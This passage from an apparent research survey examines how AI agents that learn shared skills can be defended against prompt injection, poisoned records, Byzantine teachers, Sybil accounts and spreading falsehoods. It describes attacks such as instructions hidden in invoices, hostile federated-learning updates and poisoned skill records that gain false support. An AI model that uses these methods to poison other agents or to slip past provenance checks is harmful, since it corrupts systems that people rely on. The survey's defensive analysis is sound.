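Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues presented CaMeL in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). CaMeL protects an agent during a single task by keeping untrusted text away from the model that decides what to do. It builds on Simon Willison's Dual LLM pattern. As *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) explains, the model that can use tools in this pattern never sees untrusted data, which is read by a second model without tools.

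Suppose B's user asks it to total this month's invoices and email the result to Dana. The first model sees only this request and plans to read the invoices, get the total and email it to Dana. The second model reads the invoices and works out the total. The software stores the total in a variable and puts it into the email without showing it to the first model. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes storing the answer in a variable as the core of the method.

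An instruction hidden in an invoice therefore can't add a step or change the recipient, even if it fools the second model. The system's structure guarantees this, whether or not anything recognises the attack. CaMeL also attaches permissions to data, so the software can check whether a value may go to a particular recipient. But the hidden instruction can still make the second model report a false total.

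In Louck's experiments, a CaMeL-style defence did no better than no defence. Louck wrote this version for the comparison and made it treat everything in long-term memory as clean. The result shows what happens if stored lessons lose their labels between tasks, but it isn't a test of CaMeL itself.

CaMeL's separation makes the agent somewhat less flexible. If a note in the folder gives a new location for the March invoices, the first model can't read it and change the plan. But without the separation, a system that tracks labels can also become too restrictive, because it treats anything derived from both trusted and untrusted data as untrusted. One web page can then make the system treat all of B's later work as untrusted.

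*APPA* (2026) tries to avoid this by letting an agent inspect untrusted data in a separate compartment. No attacks succeeded in 1,320 protected test runs, and utility was between 64.2% and 91%. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) finds that the loss of usefulness depends heavily on how a system's agents are connected, and that giving sensitive tools only to particular agents can reduce that loss.

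### Can a learner improve without new permissions?

One objection is that some useful lessons consist of new things to do. A skill for converting invoices at today's exchange rate is worthless if B can't go online to get the rate. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) acknowledges that agents may have good reason to follow outside documentation and that strict rules can prevent this. In CaMeL, if the first model may not read A's skill, it can't learn A's way of planning the work. But if B's firm marks the skill as trusted so that the model can read it, CaMeL no longer protects B from the skill.

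The objection succeeds against a rule that B's permissions may never change, but is weaker against a rule that a lesson can't change them by itself. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to follow a recipe, and so authorises its steps within the limits of that request. B's firm could likewise allow the invoice skill to contact one exchange-rate service and nothing else.

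The firm first has to know which permissions a skill needs. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) proposes that publishers sign a list of them. If a spreadsheet skill's list includes access to stored passwords, the firm can see this before installing the skill, and the signature identifies the publisher. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* would let B use a new skill immediately but require a person to approve every action that B can't undo. Once someone has verified the skill, B would need approval only for actions outside the skill's list.

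B could also follow A's skill in full inside a restricted sub-agent. *Language-Based Agent Control* describes a version of the two-model design in which the sub-agent may use tools but loses access to sensitive ones after reading untrusted data. B could then use A's method for any work that doesn't need those sensitive tools.

These replies answer most of the objection, but they make more work for people. If B asks for approval forty times a day, its user will probably stop reading the requests. The firm may also have to approve a permission without knowing whether the skill needs it, especially if it wanted the skill because its staff didn't know how to do the job.

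A skill can also do harm using only the permissions it needs. A's rule about duplicate orders only requires B to edit the spreadsheet it is cleaning, so limiting new permissions wouldn't stop B from deleting a split shipment. Working on copies makes that mistake reversible, as long as B can't change the originals.

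## Asking several teachers

Limiting B's permissions won't keep it from deleting a split shipment, but B might catch the mistake by asking other agents about the same two rows and following the majority.

How much this helps depends on whether the teachers are independent. Two teachers are independent if finding out that one is wrong about a question doesn't change the chance that the other is wrong. Suppose B asks five independent teachers whether a row is a duplicate, and each is right 80% of the time. The majority is right if at least three of them are, which has a probability of

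$$\sum_{k=3}^{5}\binom{5}{k}\,0.8^k\,0.2^{5-k}\approx 0.94 .$$

If four of the teachers just repeat what the fifth told them, all five are right or wrong together, and the majority is right only 80% of the time.

B may get five matching answers from five independent teachers, or from one teacher and four copies. If B first thought "duplicate" and "genuine" were equally likely, the matching answer becomes 1,024 times as likely as the other one when the teachers are independent, but only 4 times as likely when four are copies. B can't tell which case it is in from the answers alone, so it has to know where the teachers got them.

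### When some of the teachers lie

Liars make a majority vote less reliable well before they outnumber the honest teachers. If one of the five always gives the wrong answer and the other four are independent and right 80% of the time, the majority is right 82% of the time. With two liars it is right only 51% of the time, so B would do better to ask a single honest teacher. B could give less weight to teachers with a bad record, but only if it has a history with each of them.

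Computer scientists call a participant Byzantine if it may report anything, whether because it is broken or because someone hostile controls it. Byzantine participants may also coordinate their false reports. The term goes back to a 1982 paper by Leslie Lamport and colleagues. *ByzFL* (2025), a software library for testing defences against such participants, cites that paper as the classical source.

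When the answers are numbers, B has to choose how to combine them. Suppose B asks how many days must separate two rows with the same order number for the second to count as a genuine shipment. Five honest agents answer 9, 10, 10, 11 and 12.

| Reports | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| The five honest ones | 10.4 | 10 |
| With two hostile reports of 1,000 | 293 | 11 |
| With six hostile reports of 1,000 | 550 | 1,000 |

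A single hostile teacher can move the mean of the reports any distance by reporting a large enough number. The median stays between the lowest and highest honest reports as long as fewer than half of the reports are hostile. At least half of all reports are at or above the median, so at least one of those must be honest. By the same reasoning, at least one honest report is at or below the median.

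Liars can still push the median towards the edge of the honest range. Here two liars move it by only one day, but they could move it much further if the honest answers ranged from 2 to 40 days. The median therefore protects B best when the honest teachers nearly agree.

### Robust learning among many agents

Researchers have developed this idea furthest in federated reinforcement learning. Each agent practises the same task in its own copy of the environment and works out an update, which is a proposed change to the shared policy. It sends the update to a central server but keeps its trajectories private. The server combines the updates and sends back a new policy.

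*Fault-Tolerant Federated Reinforcement Learning with Theoretical Guarantee* (Fan, Ma and colleagues, 2021) adds a filter to the server. The filter finds updates that lie close to more than half of the others, picks a central one among them and discards any update too far from it. If every honest update lies within a distance $\sigma$ of the correct one, any hostile update that passes the filter is within $3\sigma$ of the correct one. The proof requires an honest majority and a trustworthy server.

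Fan and colleagues tested the filter with ten agents, three of them hostile. On a simulated running task, two standard methods without the filter did worse than an agent learning alone. With the filter, the group learned about as well as ten honest agents. Even three attackers who knew exactly how the filter worked made the results only slightly worse.

A later attack did much more damage. In *Provably Robust Federated Reinforcement Learning*, Fang, Wang and Gong (2025) designed hostile updates to turn the direction of the combined update as far as possible, instead of just making it larger. With nine of 30 agents hostile, the reward that the 2021 method earned for balancing a pole on a cart fell from 500 to 101.4, or to 242.6 when the attackers could see only their own updates.

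Their defence splits the agents into groups, trains a separate policy in each group and lets the policies vote on every action. With five groups, this brought the reward back to 500. Fang and colleagues also prove that hostile agents can't change the result of a vote if they number at most about half the winning margin. With five groups, that margin is at most five votes, so the proof covers at most two hostile agents, but the test had nine. The defence must therefore have depended partly on the robust rule each group used internally. When the groups used plain averages instead, the vote did not protect them.

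In *Learning from Unreliable Trajectories*, Maity and Mitra (2026) make it easier to tell lies from honest variation. Each agent averages many observations before it reports, which brings the honest reports closer together. The server then uses a trimmed mean, which limits the influence of extreme reports. In a simulation with 2,000 agents, two hostile agents made the plain mean useless, while the trimmed mean remained stable with 20.

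Maity and Mitra also show what more teachers can and can't do. With $N$ agents, $T$ observations per agent and a hostile share $\varepsilon$, the error is at most on the order of

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{NT}}+\frac{\varepsilon}{\sqrt{T}},$$

leaving out logarithms and factors that depend on the task. More agents reduce only the first term. The second term falls only if each agent gathers more experience, and Maity and Mitra prove that no method can avoid it. The two terms are equal when $N=1/\varepsilon^2$. If 10% of the agents are hostile, that is 100 agents, and beyond roughly that number B gains little by asking more of them.

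When agents have seen different situations, the method needs an honest majority among the agents that have seen each situation, not just an honest majority overall. Suppose 30 agents teach B, but only three claim to have handled split shipments. If two of those three are liars, they could decide what B learns about split shipments, even though the other 28 agents are honest.

All three methods also assume that the agents are learning essentially the same task. Fang and colleagues added some random noise to the rewards, but the firms that teach B differ in more than noise. If two of seven firms split their shipments, their correct reports will look like outliers, and a median will filter them out. B would then learn the majority's rule about duplicates, which is too broad for any firm that splits shipments.

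B can't take the median of seven skill files, but it could run each one on a separate copy of the spreadsheet and delete a row only if most of the skills delete it. This kind of voting works only for actions B can compare. If one skill sends the spreadsheet to a stranger during its run, the results from the other six can't undo that.

### When most of the reports are false

Once half the reports are hostile, a learner may be unable to tell which half to believe, because the hostile reports can look just like the honest ones except that every number is 15 days higher. *Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) shows that the learner can still produce a short list of answers, at least one of which is good. This is called list-decodable learning.

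Suppose 100 agents report the cut-off in days, B knows that at least 30 of them are honest, and the honest reports lie close together. B looks for separate groups of at least 30 similar reports. There can be at most three, perhaps around 10, 25 and 60 days, and one of them contains the honest reports. Liars can join the honest group only by reporting similar numbers, so they can't move its average far. Any other liars end up in another group or in none. Charikar and colleagues extend this reasoning to problems with many dimensions, where similar groups are much harder to find.

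B then needs a trust anchor to choose from the list. Charikar and colleagues expect that, to choose among $m$ answers, a learner needs on the order of $\log m$ trusted examples. If an attacker adds 900 fake agents, only 3% of the reports are honest and the list may grow from three answers to 33. The list would then be eleven times as long, but B's bookkeeper would have to check only about three times as many cases, because $\log_2 m$ rises from about 1.6 to 5.

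Suppose B could learn a rule from three trusted examples but has none. It can instead draw three examples at random from data that is 30% honest, and all three will be honest about one time in 37. If B does this 200 times and learns a rule from each draw, the chance that at least one rule came entirely from honest examples is over 99%. B still can't tell which rule that is without a trusted example.

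This result is more hopeful than the failure of the median suggests, but B has to know roughly what share of the data is honest. The possible error grows as that share falls. When B estimates an average, the error is on the order of $\sigma/\sqrt{\alpha}$, where $\alpha$ is the honest share and $\sigma$ measures the spread of the honest data. A few trusted examples are also unlikely to reveal a backdoor.

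### Requiring support from separate users

A shared service like SkillClaw reads the teachers' records, rather than asking them questions, and decides whether a pattern is common enough to teach. Chen and colleagues developed an attack that could succeed with just three hostile records in thirty. They also piloted a check on where the support for a pattern comes from. It requires support from at least three users and three clusters of related records, rejects a pattern if one source supplies most of the support, and penalises records with very similar text.

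The check blocked all 25 attempts to add a data-leaking step when the hostile records came from a single cluster. It also accepted one harmless pattern that five varied sessions supported.

These results are weak evidence of how well the check would work in practice. A rule that requires three clusters has to reject a pattern from one cluster, so the 25 successes mostly confirm that the software applied the rule. Chen and colleagues also assumed that the service could sort the records correctly into candidate patterns. With only one harmless example, we can't estimate how many good lessons the check would reject. If only two of the thirty firms split their shipments, the exception that B needs would fail the check even though it is true.

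The check is weakest against Sybil identities, accounts that one party runs while posing as several independent sources. The attacker in Chen and colleagues' study needed three records. To pass the check, it would have to send them from three accounts, vary the wording and make the accounts look unrelated. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that coordinated accounts may imitate diversity this way, but they didn't test it. Doing so may not be difficult, since one party in the registries published skills under the names of 85 brands.

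Sybil identities undermine the other methods too. An attacker with six accounts can outvote five honest teachers, and a median fails once fake accounts submit half of the reports. Signatures don't prevent this, because one party can hold any number of keys. A service would do better to count something that is harder to fake than an account, such as companies it has contracts with. But that would exclude honest contributors without a contract.

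### Teachers that make the same mistakes

Even honest teachers with no connection to one another may not make mistakes independently. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of language models on multiple-choice questions. In one collection, 71 models answered 14,042 questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they chose at random among the wrong answers. In a second collection, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%.

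Models shared more errors when they came from the same company, had the same architecture or were similar in size. More accurate models also shared more errors, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for these factors. B therefore can't make its teachers independent just by choosing good models from five different companies.

Some of the agreement may be harmless, since a mistake in the answer key would make two correct models appear to share an error. Models may also agree because one wrong option is often more tempting than the others. B needs a second opinion on such questions, but asking more teachers won't help if they all choose the same wrong option. The models are also from 2025 or earlier.

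A small amount of shared error can remove much of the benefit of voting. Suppose five teachers are each right 80% of the time overall. If their errors are independent, the majority is right 94% of the time. If 10% of questions fool all five and their errors on the rest are independent, the majority is right only 89% of the time. Asking a thousand such teachers would raise this to at most 90%.

The same problem affects a model that checks other models' work. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the standard for grading others. This overstated the accuracy of weaker models, because the grader marked wrong answers correct when they matched its own. So if B's firm has a model review A's skill, the firm should also compare the model's verdicts with a person's on some cases.

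B can also make its teachers less independent by letting them see one another's answers. The position paper *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026) reports on agents that assess applications one after another. Small models agreed about 90% of the time and corrected 20% of errors. Models with 70 billion parameters or more agreed over 99.9% of the time and corrected under 0.1%. The paper attributes this to later agents deferring to the first one, but the large models might have agreed even if they had worked separately. In either case, B should collect every answer before it shows any of them to the other teachers.

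### When a skill seems to confirm itself

Using a shared skill can create records that seem to support it. Suppose three hostile records introduce a harmful step into the shared spreadsheet skill. The following week, agents at thirty honest firms use the skill and carry out the step. The service now has thirty records from thirty firms containing that step. These could easily pass the check for three users and three clusters, although they all trace back to the original three records.

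Chen and colleagues did not measure this feedback loop. It can occur only if agents follow the harmful step and the service treats their records as new evidence. It doesn't require an attacker, because a false rule that A wrote in good faith could gain support in the same way if the service doesn't detect the failures the rule causes.

Chen and colleagues propose two remedies. The service could record which version of a skill each agent used, to separate new evidence from behaviour that an earlier version caused. It could also run tasks without the skill. If agents take a step only when the skill tells them to, their records are not evidence that the step is useful.

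### How false claims spread

Experiments on groups of agents give some idea of how far one false claim can spread. In *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), agents with no hostile intent debated questions after one of them had read a false passage without any warning. The paper measures how often an agent that disagreed with the misinformed agent switches to the misinformed agent's answer on the next turn. It also measures how often agents switch to the answer of an ordinary dissenting agent, which helps separate the effect of the false passage from the usual effect of disagreement.

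*Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (2026) simulated larger groups. Each of 1,000 agents, all running on the small model Mistral 7B, decided whether to share a social-media post each time another of its neighbours shared it. For one post about gun rights, in a random network where agents had two neighbours on average, about 3% of the agents had to start sharing for the post to reach half of them, compared with 6% when agents had five neighbours on average. For the other posts, more connections made the spread easier. Having a few very well-connected agents in the network generally made it easier too. These percentages don't carry over to lessons about spreadsheets, because the agents were instructed to maximise engagement and sharing a post doesn't mean believing it.

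*From Spark to Fire* (2026) models the spread of one falsehood among agents that reuse each other's work. A simplified version shows what slows it. Suppose each agent reads the output of $d$ others, accepts the falsehood from any one of them with probability $\beta$, and drops it again with probability $\delta$ per round, for example because it checks the claim. While few agents hold the falsehood, the share $s$ that do changes as

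$$s_{t+1}\approx(1-\delta+\beta d)\,s_t .$$

The falsehood spreads if $\beta d>\delta$ and otherwise dies out. With $\beta=0.1$, $\delta=0.3$ and four sources per agent, the number of agents that hold it grows by about 10% a round. That number would shrink if each agent read only two others, or if better checking raised $\delta$ to 0.5. Asking more teachers can therefore help B with a single question but make the whole group more vulnerable if every agent passes on what it hears without checking it.

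Memory lowers $\delta$, because an agent can reread a stored falsehood long after the conversation it came from. *Flooding Spread of Manipulated Knowledge in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Communities* (2024) found that harmless agents which stored their chat histories were still influenced by false claims in later conversations. *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes that agents track where each claim came from, verify claims across agents and clean up their memories. *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (2026) treats preventing false beliefs and correcting existing ones as separate tasks. B therefore needs to check new claims before storing them and review its stored notes when a teacher turns out to have been wrong.
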